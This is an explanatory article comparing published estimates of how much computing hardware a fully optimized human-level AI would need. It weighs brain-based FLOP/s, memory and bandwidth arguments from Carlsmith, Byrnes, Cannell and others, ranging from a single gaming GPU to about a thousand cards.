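# How little computing hardware a human-level AI would need after full optimization

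## What the question asks, and how the brain is used to answer it

A better program often does the same job on less hardware. People who study the future of artificial intelligence have asked how little hardware a human-level AI, meaning an AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would need if programmers made it as efficient as they could. Published answers range from a 1980s personal computer to several thousand modern graphics cards, or GPUs, which have their own memory and do many arithmetic operations in parallel.

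The amount of hardware needed affects who could run a human-level AI and how many copies could start work soon after the first one. A government can keep track of a few data centres with thousands of specialised chips, but hardly of every gaming PC.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) asks what it takes to run a human-level AI three years after the method for building it has become widely known. By then, programmers will have removed some of the waste, but probably not all of it. The question excludes training, the computation that produces the AI, which usually takes far more computation than running it. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ arithmetic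 operations to classify one picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

The answer also depends on what "human-level" means. Byrnes means an AI that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. The forecasting site Metaculus asked a similar question with a much lower bar, yet its forecasts were far higher than his. In January 2023, the median of 108 forecasters was that such an AI would need 3×10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second five years after it was first demonstrated. Byrnes suggests this is because a scaled-up version of the language models of the time might pass the Metaculus test by brute force, and such a model could be huge. He thought an AI of von Neumann's ability would need important new ideas, and a program built on those ideas could well be smaller.

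A reader commenting on his post wanted another standard, which was an AI with the equivalent of an IQ of 130 to 150 that can turn computing power into research without help. The reader argued that the AI's speed would make up for its lack of genius.

### Speed, memory and bandwidth

A computer can fall short in three ways. It can do too few operations per second, usually measured in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. It can have too little memory to hold the AI's knowledge. Or it can have enough of both and still fetch data too slowly, because a GPU does its arithmetic in one place and keeps most of its data in another. The number of bytes it can fetch per second is its memory bandwidth.

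Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of early 2023, does about 8×10¹³ FLOP/s and reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory. If an AI occupied 20 gigabytes and had to read all of it at every step of thought, the card could run only fifty steps a second, and faster arithmetic would not help. Most published answers are given only in FLOP/s, which leaves out this limit. Byrnes thinks one such card would probably be enough for a human-level AI. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell replied that a single model the size of the brain would need about a hundred of them because of the limited bandwidth. Cannell estimates that training such an AI would take about a thousand GPUs, again because of memory.

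A hardware overhang exists if the world already has more computing hardware than the first human-level AI needs when it arrives, so that many copies, or faster ones, can run at once. A software overhang is the efficiency still to be gained from better algorithms on the same hardware. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 1,000 GPUs to think at human speed, and the world has ten million. Because of this hardware overhang, 10,000 copies can run immediately. If better algorithms later cut the requirement to one GPU per copy, the software overhang was a factor of 1,000, and the same ten million GPUs can run ten million copies.

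### The brain as an upper bound

Nobody has written a fully optimized human-level AI, so nobody can measure how much hardware it would need. Most estimates therefore start from the human brain. They try to estimate how much computation the brain does, because a computer with that capacity should be enough, given the right software.

Showing that some amount of hardware is enough doesn't show that less would fail. Carlsmith compares the situation to that of someone who wants to build a bridge and wonders whether they have enough bricks. If the one old bridge nearby contains, say, 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough. The minimum could be much lower, because a single bridge doesn't show how few bricks a bridge can be built with.

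There are reasons to expect that an optimized AI could need less hardware than the brain. Evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, and it had to work within limits on volume and energy, with slow and unreliable parts. It also had almost no time to select for scientific ability. In 2018 remarks that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that people playing chess feel they are using all their intelligence, yet a computation much smaller than an insect's brain plays far better. By Byrnes's rough estimate, a superhuman chess network probably needs fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, and that nobody knows how much better, so he did not conclude that science needs equally little computation.

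The bound is less secure as a prediction of what engineers will achieve in a few years. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that it would hold only if researchers find the best algorithm for a given amount of hardware soon after that hardware appears, and if evolution did not find algorithms that humans cannot discover. She added that computers had already passed the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate for the brain, and that no human-level AI had followed.

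Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary design by trial and error. He mostly rejects the view, held by some people, that programmers will lag behind evolution for a long time because the brain's finely tuned machinery is hard to reproduce. If he is wrong, a small machine could still run a human-level AI in principle, but nobody would have the program for it three years later.

### Carlsmith's four methods

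Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, including learning new tasks, and consulted more than thirty experts. He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals between nerve cells and estimates how much arithmetic it takes to imitate each one.

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ nerve cells, or neurons, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith takes it that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, where many earlier writers had assumed ten or a hundred times a second. Each firing sends an electrical pulse, a spike, to the synapses that the neuron makes with others. That gives

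10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

A simple model of one spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated, and arrives at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He gets the same range by allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether it fires. He thinks this range plausibly covers learning too, since some of the processes involved are slow. The brain's other signals, such as certain chemical ones, should add little because they are slower, less precise or rarer.

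The range could be too low or too high. A very detailed neural network model of a single neuron, by Beniaguev and colleagues, could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so a program may not need to imitate each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, and scales up the computing power required to the whole brain. Moravec judged that 10⁹ calculations per second could replace the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye. The scaling factor from retina to whole brain is between a thousand and a million, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so his figure becomes 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more. Neural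 networks that predict the retina's output need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and scaling those up by the same factors gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Carlsmith makes a similar estimate from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier working at the human rate of ten pictures a second needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he guesses what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation human-level performance would take. He calls these guesses "very made-up". His most demanding guesses give 3×10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and his middle ones give about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶.

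Physics gives a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7×10²¹ erasures a second. If every FLOP erased a single bit, the limit would be 7×10²¹ FLOP/s. If every FLOP erased as many bits as it does in the multiplier circuits of current chips, the limit would be nearer 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This limit is not strict, because the brain may not work in anything like FLOPs, and in theory a computation can be done with very few erasures.

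The only specific argument Byrnes found for the high Metaculus forecast relies on the same principle. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote on Metaculus that he would be surprised if neurons were not within a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of Landauer's limit. Byrnes answers that a nerve fibre uses energy in proportion to its length just to carry a signal, which computes nothing. This is a good objection, because much of the brain's energy may go to moving signals rather than computing.

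Finally, the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith reports two attempts at this but did not vet them. Christiano found the brain's communication capacity comparable to or lower than that of a V100, a data-centre GPU that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts scaled up from the communication rates of supercomputers and got 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

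Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, more likely than not, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He assumes adequate memory and bandwidth, and warns that the right software may be very hard to create. He also says that none of the four methods directly estimates the minimum, which could be lower than all of his figures.

### The low end, and two arguments against it

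Yudkowsky puts the minimum far below them. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably get "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel chip from 1982, perhaps with some loss of fine motor control. He would not be surprised if human programmers got no lower than a home computer from 1995, even after something like a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. Both claims also differ from the question Byrnes asks, which gives ordinary programmers three years.

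Some writers on the forum LessWrong think a laptop would very likely be enough to run a human-level AI. They rely on intuitions that the brain does not seem to store information very densely, that everyday thinking may not need much arithmetic, and that clever compression can fit a lot of information into little space. Their claim is much milder than Yudkowsky's, since a good modern laptop is only roughly 10 to 100 times slower than a top gaming card.

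One plausible objection to the 286 claim, according to Byrnes, is that the chip is too slow to make sense of live video. Doing so takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A small grey 320-by-240 frame contains 76,800 pixels. At thirty frames a second, a 286 running at 12.5 million clock cycles per second has about five cycles for each pixel, but a single addition that fetches a number from memory takes seven.

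A program could skip most of the pixels, though. It could first read one pixel in sixteen, with nearly ninety cycles for each, to find the object that matters, and then read closely only the patch around that object. Human eyes work similarly, seeing sharply only in a patch about one degree across. Blind people also do science, so the argument limits the machine's vision more than its thinking.

Byrnes's second objection is about memory. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and better software can't fit more information than that into it. He suspects that the world is too complicated to capture in 16 megabytes, and that the chip is too slow to work out missing facts each time it needs them. A disk would add room but would be much slower to read. This objection applies to thinking in general, and it also counts against the 1995 home computer, which typically had no more than 16 megabytes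 installed. However, it rests on a hunch, since nobody knows how much stored knowledge human-level ability requires. The two objections make the 286 claim look unlikely but don't refute it.

Arguments like this, which try to set a minimum, are rare in the debate because, as Carlsmith notes, it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is strictly required. One working program would prove that a machine is big enough, but to prove it too small, someone would have to rule out every program that fits on it. A commenter under Byrnes's post made this point about the 1995 computer, which can hold the whole genome of a very simple bacterium, about 1.3 million base pairs, along with a simple model of every atom in the bacterium's largest protein. The commenter suggested that this might be enough to design better hardware and move onto it, and that it would be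 very hard to prove otherwise.

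## One gaming graphics card: Steven Byrnes's estimate

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one top gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090 card, is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives an 85% probability that a top gaming PC of 2033 will run one at a fifth of human speed or better, assuming that nothing disrupts chip-making before then. In June 2024, after correcting two mistakes in his argument, he stood by both forecasts.

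### The brain's arithmetic

Byrnes begins with Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses and lowers it. Byrnes traces the higher of Carlsmith's two synapse counts, 10¹⁵, to an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounded several numbers up at once. That calculation also gave every neuron the thousands of synapses that only certain large cells have. He keeps 10¹⁴. He thinks the average firing rate is nearer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1, because the fastest-firing cells are small and account for few of the synapses. For each spike he allows 1 FLOP, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. That gives

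10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The RTX 4090 does 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close to the top of this range and about eight times the bottom.

The figure of 1 FLOP is the least certain of the three. Byrnes bases it partly on a model of how neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, combine their inputs. In a simplified version that he gave to a commenter, synapses sit in clusters of ten along the neuron's branches, and a cluster produces a small spike of its own only if all ten receive a spike at the same moment. A program would only have to check whether this happened in at least one cluster, which takes less computation than one FLOP per spike.

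The commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI, thought that a synapse does more, multiplying the incoming signal by its own strength and adding the result to a running total, as in an artificial neural network. Byrnes answered that adding everything up would be wrong for synapses far apart, because their voltages don't combine. He admits that real neurons are messier than his simplified one.

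A multiplication and an addition are only two FLOPs, so this disagreement hardly changes the total. The engineer still arrived at 6.8×10¹⁶ operations per second, mainly by updating every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a program can skip the synapses that receive no spike. Cannell doubts that a GPU can do this efficiently.

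### Rewriting the algorithm instead of simulating the neurons

Byrnes expects programmers to need fewer than one operation per spike once they understand what the neurons compute. He compares two ways of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator's chip as that chip multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer.

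In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to run its games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games well enough, with a few fixes for particular titles. Another program simulates very old games transistor by transistor. In 2011 it could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC available.

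For the brain, Byrnes guesses that rewriting the algorithm might cut the computation by a factor of 100, to about 10¹² FLOP/s, or around 1% of what the card can do. He acknowledges that he doesn't justify this number. The console example gives a similar ratio, since 3 gigahertz is 120 times 25 megahertz. But the programmers who wrote the cruder imitations of the console could see at once when a game went wrong, and nobody yet knows which features of a neuron a program can leave out. The estimate may also include some of this saving already, because 1 FLOP per spike ignores most of what goes on inside a neuron. It is safer to treat the factor as a margin for error, and Byrnes does much the same by keeping 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as his upper bound.

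Byrnes sees other savings too. An AI scientist doesn't need a sense of smell, though leaving out such things might save only a factor of two. He thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to compensate for slow nerve signals, a problem chips don't have. He doesn't expect a wholly different design to beat the brain's method by orders of magnitude. When people propose one, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better.

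### Davidad's objection

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, estimates that the brain performs about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, compared with Byrnes's estimate of about 1. He cites learning as the reason for his higher figure. A synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the timing of spikes, to within about ten milliseconds, and slower chemical processes inside the cell may adjust other properties. Davidad models each small compartment of a neuron as a system of about ten quantities that each change about a hundred times a second, which gives about 1,000 updates per second. For 10¹⁴ synapses, this comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s.

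Researchers often ignore these processes because they are too slow to affect a thought in progress. Davidad replies that they can still affect what the brain learns, and says his estimate would be much lower for an AI that didn't learn. Byrnes can't leave learning out of his estimate by treating it as part of training, because he believes a real human-level AI must keep learning as it works.

Byrnes could answer with his argument about simulation. A transistor is a complicated physical object but serves as a switch in a working computer, and a neuron's ten quantities might likewise be details that a program can omit. Byrnes also guesses that fewer than one spike in a hundred has to do with learning, since he thinks the cortex changes only when something surprises it. If Davidad's 1,000 FLOP were needed only 1% of the time, the total would still be 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or twelve cards. Getting down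 to one card would require at least part of the saving from rewriting the algorithm.

### How much a person knows

The card must also store the AI's knowledge. At one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, the AI would take up 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes. Byrnes originally estimated that the brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of knowledge.

He based this figure on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. At full precision they take up 700 gigabytes, and Byrnes guesses that compression could reduce this to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 holds a hundred times more knowledge of things like vocabulary and celebrity gossip than any one person does, so a person would need about 1 gigabyte for it. From brain scans and studies of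 brain damage, he estimates that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores this kind of knowledge. If the rest stores information just as densely, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes.

As a check, he calculates that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second would reach 10 gigabytes in 25 years. He thinks that rate is, if anything, too high. He also doubts that sight, hearing and movement need much more storage, because he believes existing programs for recognising speech or controlling robots would each compress to less than a gigabyte.

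On this estimate, the brain has a thousand synapses for every bit it stores. Byrnes gives two reasons that partly explain the excess. First, the visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches that must each learn separately to detect edges, whereas a program can store the method once and apply it everywhere. Second, synapses both store information and compute with it, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

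One commenter objected, fairly, that Byrnes assumed his conclusion by supposing that a 2022 language model already held everything that human-level language ability requires. Byrnes thinks that people outdo such models mainly at working out things they don't yet know, and he attributes this more to how people learn than to how much they have stored. If he is wrong about that, his starting figure of 1 gigabyte is too low.

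If the AI's knowledge took up 10 gigabytes, the card could read all of it 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought, though he has no tight argument for it. People seem to use only a little of their memory at any moment. For example, someone can look at a painting and not think of a similar drawing from childhood until a friend mentions it. That would be unlikely if the brain searched all of its memory several times a second.

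The AI also needs memory for its passing thoughts, which Byrnes expects to take up comparatively little space. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has 20 billion neurons, so storing even one byte per neuron would take 20 gigabytes. He is therefore right only if the program doesn't track each neuron separately. He expects it won't have to, because neurons in the cortex form tightly connected groups of about a hundred, and a program could treat each group as a single unit.

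### The correction of 2024

A commenter then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes reckons that the text of those books might compress to about 3 gigabytes, which would still fit. But Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress, and he may have remembered more than the bare text. In June 2024 Byrnes called his claim of 10 gigabytes shaky and said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes.

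The card could read 100 gigabytes of data only ten times a second, and its memory could hold less than a quarter of it. The rest would have to go on four more cards, or in the PC's main memory or on its disk, which the card reads much more slowly.

Byrnes didn't change his probabilities because he had already allowed for errors of this size. He doesn't explain how 100 gigabytes would fit on the card, but his point about idle memories helps, since the AI can keep knowledge it isn't using on the disk. Peek's feats also show how much a brain can hold, but an AI may need far less, since it doesn't have to memorize a telephone book to do science. The correction therefore weakens the memory estimate more than it weakens the conclusion.

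The second mistake was to overlook the difference between the knowledge a brain uses and the storage it needs to learn. Byrnes now suspects that the brain keeps track of a vast number of unlikely guesses about the world, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why engineers get better results from training a large model and then compressing it than from training a small one. The idea also helped him see why memory bandwidth might be a serious limit, as Cannell believes. But because he thinks so few spikes are involved in learning, he expects a running AI to work mostly from a small, compressed store.

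### Where Byrnes thinks he could be wrong

Byrnes also lists ways his estimate could be too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, reach human level by brute force instead, and still not have found the principle a few years later. Second are problems that he, and possibly everyone else, has not thought of. Third is the possibility that his memory argument is deeply confused and he should have counted synapses. An AI might then need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory, which would fill roughly 400 to 4,000 cards.

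Byrnes worries less that programmers will settle on a needlessly complicated design in which only one small part matters. This has happened before, when language programs used attention, a technique that picks out the relevant parts of a text, alongside many other components that later proved unnecessary. He expects that somebody would notice within three years and remove the excess. Finally, he lists Cannell's criticisms, which led him to lower his probabilities a little before he published them.

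A missed principle would only delay the efficient program, whereas an error about memory would raise the minimum itself.

### Training on a single card

All this concerns an already trained AI. To estimate how much computation training would take, Byrnes again looks at people. It takes about 20 years to turn a newborn into a competent engineer, so the upbringing uses roughly 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that the same ratio for AI might be "several hundred million", which Byrnes believes Karnofsky extrapolated from language models. That is about seven orders of magnitude higher than the human ratio.

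Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap, except that different algorithms need different amounts of computing resources. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a network as large as the brain would ideally keep learning for millions of years, but that people die long before then. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap, partly because he doesn't think the brain's memory is large enough.

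If the ratio is close to 20, hardware that can run a human-level AI might also be able to train one. Byrnes claimed this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he guessed that something like one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He expected training to take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. His example, GPT-4, took 2×10²⁵ operations, so the new AI would take about 2×10²². This roughly agrees with his estimate for the brain, since 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is 6×10²² operations.

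Byrnes says training on a single card might take many months. At 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s, an RTX 4090 would need more than seven years for 2×10²² operations. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it would need about eight months, but it can approach that speed only when multiplying large blocks of numbers. His estimate therefore holds only if the algorithm suits that kind of arithmetic or needs even fewer operations than he suggests. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre cards, and to finish in a couple of weeks.

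### The undiscovered algorithm

No known method can train a human-level AI with so little hardware. Byrnes's claim depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex and far more efficient than today's language models. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that such an algorithm must exist because people have one. As Byrnes sees it, the cortex is a fairly uniform learning machine made of about 100 million similar units. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees split. Yet people with that same design went on to invent farming and space rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works. Byrnes thought in 2025 that someone would probably figure out the algorithm in 5 to 25 years.

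Researchers could have missed such an algorithm despite its value. Writing in 2025, Byrnes compared the search to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He noted that a proof can take a great deal of work to find and still look simple in hindsight. But even if the algorithm exists, the cortex is evidence only that it can run on neurons. Byrnes still needs his estimates of the brain's arithmetic and memory to conclude that it would run on one graphics card.

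He held to the claim in 2026 but gave no new number. In February, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he wrote that the AI he expects would need very little computation to get from a blank start to human level if programmers implement it efficiently. In July, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he described a scenario in which the computing requirements, including those for training, are far lower than most people imagine. He assumed this and offered no new argument for it.

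*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026) disputes the training claim. It argues that prior knowledge helps explain why people learn many things from far less data than AI needs, a gap that some take as a sign that a much better algorithm is waiting to be found. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning about the world. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game in 2018, so that players could no longer guess what things were for, the time people took to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

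The brain is also very large, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example. AI can save data in other ways, such as practising inside a learned simulation of the world, but this usually takes more computation. According to the critique, training a human-level AI would need at least 1,000 times more computation than the best gaming card can supply.

Byrnes replied that he does think the brain learns from less data, but that he based his low figure mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does. The critique doesn't examine that estimate in detail, so its main argument doesn't refute his main reason. It also expresses much less confidence about running an AI than about training one. A finished model can be much smaller than the system that produced it, and the critique accepts that a human-level AI might fit on one gaming card, though it probably couldn't learn much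 more there.

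## A thousand graphics cards: Jacob Cannell's estimate

Jacob Cannell agrees with Byrnes that one graphics card can do roughly as much arithmetic as a brain. But in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he points out that a 2021 graphics card had less than a thousandth of the memory a brain-sized network would need. Running even one human-level AI would therefore require about 1,000 cards, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it.

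Cannell counts 2×10¹⁴ synapses that each store about 5 bits. This comes to 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. A synapse is active about once every two seconds, and each time it does the work of one to ten arithmetic operations. That gives

2×10¹⁴ synapses × 0.5 times per second × 1 to 10 operations = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The low end of this range is the high end of Byrnes's, so the two nearly agree on how much arithmetic is needed, and both arrive at about one card per copy. They disagree about memory, and therefore about the smallest machine that works. If Byrnes is right, anyone with a good gaming PC could run a human-level AI, whereas Cannell's estimate implies that running even one would take a small data centre, which could run a thousand.

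The chip engineer who disputed Byrnes's figure of 1 FLOP per spike reached a number similar to Cannell's. The engineer calculated that 17 H100s could in theory do the brain's arithmetic, but that holding its 68 terabytes would take about 960 A100s, an older data-centre card, costing $24 million. This adds little independent support for Cannell's number, because both estimates assume that every synapse needs its own byte.

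### Why the cards can run a thousand copies

A 2022 GPU could do up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so it had to use each byte about a thousand times to keep its arithmetic units busy. A single copy of an AI uses the strength of each connection only once per step. If a thousand copies run at the same time, the GPU can fetch each connection's strength once and use it for all of them.

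For the same reason, shutting down 999 copies would not make the last one faster. Each card would still need an eighth of a second to read the roughly 125 gigabytes it holds, so the AI could take only about eight steps per second. That is close to the speed of human thought, which Cannell puts at about ten words or word fragments per second. The copies would also all be the same mind, with the same knowledge. Cannell expects the high cost of memory to produce many instances of a few minds.

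Cannell thinks the same thousand cards could train the AI in about a month, at a cost of about $1 million, if researchers knew what they still don't understand about the brain. In that month, a thousand copies of the AI would gain more than 80 years of experience in total.

He has since lowered his memory estimate. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he puts the brain's capacity at perhaps 10 terabytes and a high-end GPU's at 100 gigabytes. By those figures, a hundred GPUs could hold the network.

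### Sparse networks on dense hardware

Cannell made a more detailed case against the single card in a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He accepted that about 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses each second. But the RTX 4090 reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or at best 10¹⁵, only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are tables of numbers with few zeros. A table of the brain's connections, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving neuron, would be mostly zeros, because a neuron connects to only some of its neighbours.

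Cannell estimates that even within a small region of the cortex, at most one possible connection in ten exists. A program built for dense tables would process the empty entries too, so it would handle 10¹⁵ connections instead of 10¹⁴. It would also go through the whole table a hundred times a second, whether or not the neurons had fired:

10¹⁵ connections × 100 times per second = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This is a thousand times Byrnes's upper figure and would take 100 cards working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1,200 at the card's ordinary speed. The cerebellum's connections are sparser still, so simulating it this way would take even more computing power, although Byrnes doubts that an AI needs one.

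Memory bandwidth is a separate problem. If a single copy uses each byte it reads for only one operation, 10¹⁴ operations per second require about 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes per second, so one copy would need a hundred cards. Those cards would have only 2.4 terabytes of memory in total, far too little for a network with one byte per synapse.

The first calculation describes a program that wastes arithmetic on empty connections, and the second describes one that skips them but has to wait for data. A programmer would choose whichever needed less hardware, so the figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s matters only if skipping empty connections is impractical on a GPU. Both calculations also assume that the program reproduces the brain's network connection by connection, whereas Byrnes expects programmers to replace the network with something smaller that does the same job.

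### Compact storage or cheap computation

Cannell accepts that the brain probably holds much less than 10¹⁴ bytes of real information. He says this has little to do with how large an efficient network must be, because no network saves both computation and space.

His example is a computer's record of a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can store the scene, but the computer must use every number in the network to work out the colour of a single point. If the network had a million numbers, each point would take at least a million operations. A branching index would let the computer find each point in about twenty steps, but it would take up much more memory.

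Cannell thinks language models and the brain's language areas carry out mostly the same computation, but the model is small and uses all its parameters for every word, while the brain is large and uses only a few of its connections at a time. He cites studies in which a language model's internal activity predicted activity in the brains of people processing language.

Byrnes doubts that such studies can settle the matter. He imagines scientists who have never thought of a convolutional network, an image-recognition program that applies the same small detector all over a picture. If the visual cortex were such a network, their experiments would still show many similarities between it and the simpler networks they knew, and they would wrongly conclude that the cortex was one of the simpler networks.

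He also tests the trade-off with numbers. If compact storage made thinking expensive, GPT-3 should need more arithmetic per thought than the brain does. Byrnes estimates that GPT-3 uses about 3×10¹¹ FLOP to process one piece of text and learn from it. He compares this with a thought lasting 0.3 seconds in the tenth of the cortex that does similar work:

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.1 × 0.3 seconds = 3×10¹² FLOP.

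On this count, GPT-3 needs ten times less arithmetic than the brain, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

Cannell's recount put GPT-3 at 8×10¹¹ FLOP, because it has nearly 200 billion parameters and uses each about twice in each of two passes. He compared this with a share of the brain's computation that comes to between 3×10¹¹ and 3×10¹² FLOP, depending on whether the whole brain does 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He concluded that the two amounts are roughly equal, given the uncertainty. He added that GPT-3 runs much less efficiently than this suggests when a GPU has to fetch all its parameters for a single user.

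Even by Cannell's count, the brain's bulky storage saves it little or no arithmetic compared with GPT-3. This is evidence against his explanation for the brain's size only if GPT-3 does about as much thinking in one step as the cortex does in 0.3 seconds, which is Byrnes's rough guess.

### Size as a way to learn from less data

Cannell also suggests that the brain is large because a larger network learns more from each example. He estimates that the brain's language areas learn from at least a hundred times less text and speech than GPT-3 did. The brain can easily grow more synapses, but a person has only one lifetime to learn. AI companies have plenty of text but limited memory, so they train smaller models for longer.

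Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) makes the thousand cards look less necessary. He says there that the computation needed to train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of experience could instead train a model a hundred times smaller on far more data. At his original figure of 125 terabytes for the brain, the smaller model would fit on about a dozen 100-gigabyte cards. He doesn't think the two models would be equally capable. In 2023 he thought GPT-4 knew far more than any one person but still lacked much of a human expert's ability to handle new problems.

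He has two further arguments for a large network. One answers Christiano's point that a tiny program can beat people at chess. Cannell says a small network can learn everything worth knowing about the simple world of chess or Go, so a brain-sized one would be mostly wasted on it. The real world is so much more complicated that he sees no size at which a network would stop improving. A commenter replied that AI had also beaten human players at Dota 2, a video game far more complicated than Go.

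Cannell's other argument is that two of his estimates match. He estimates that a person's senses deliver about a million bits per second after compression, or 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, and that the brain's synapses can store the same amount. He says this match is "probably not a coincidence". But it would matter only if people needed to keep nearly everything they perceived, and Byrnes thinks they probably store fewer than 100 bits per second permanently.

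Byrnes moved closer to Cannell's view in 2024, when he conceded that a learner needs far more storage capacity than it has useful knowledge. As an illustration, he imagines a language model with 10¹¹ parameters that knows almost nothing, despite its enormous capacity, because it has trained on only one word.

In an earlier exchange, a commenter told Byrnes that capacity mattered more than stored knowledge. Byrnes replied that if a network could shrink by 99.9% without losing anything, the smaller version could probably do the learning too. The commenter pointed out that one known method for avoiding a huge network takes time that grows with the square of the number of examples, which makes it useless for large datasets.

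Byrnes still thinks the spare capacity matters little when the AI is running, because he guesses that learning involves fewer than 1% of spikes. One per cent of Cannell's 10¹⁴ bytes per second is 10¹², which is the most an RTX 4090 can read. But the spare capacity would also have to be stored, and if it took up terabytes it would have to go on a disk. Byrnes expects researchers to find ways around such limits. A single card therefore looks much more plausible for an AI that mostly applies what it knows than for one that learns constantly, as Byrnes expects.

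### The brain and the limits of physics

Cannell also argues that no ordinary computer could do the brain's work with much less energy. He says that a bit with only the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle would be wrong about half the time. With fifty times as much, or about 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules, it would fail once in 10²⁵ operations. A chip needs bits this reliable because one with 10¹⁰ transistors, each switching 10⁹ times a second, performs 10²⁵ operations in under two weeks.

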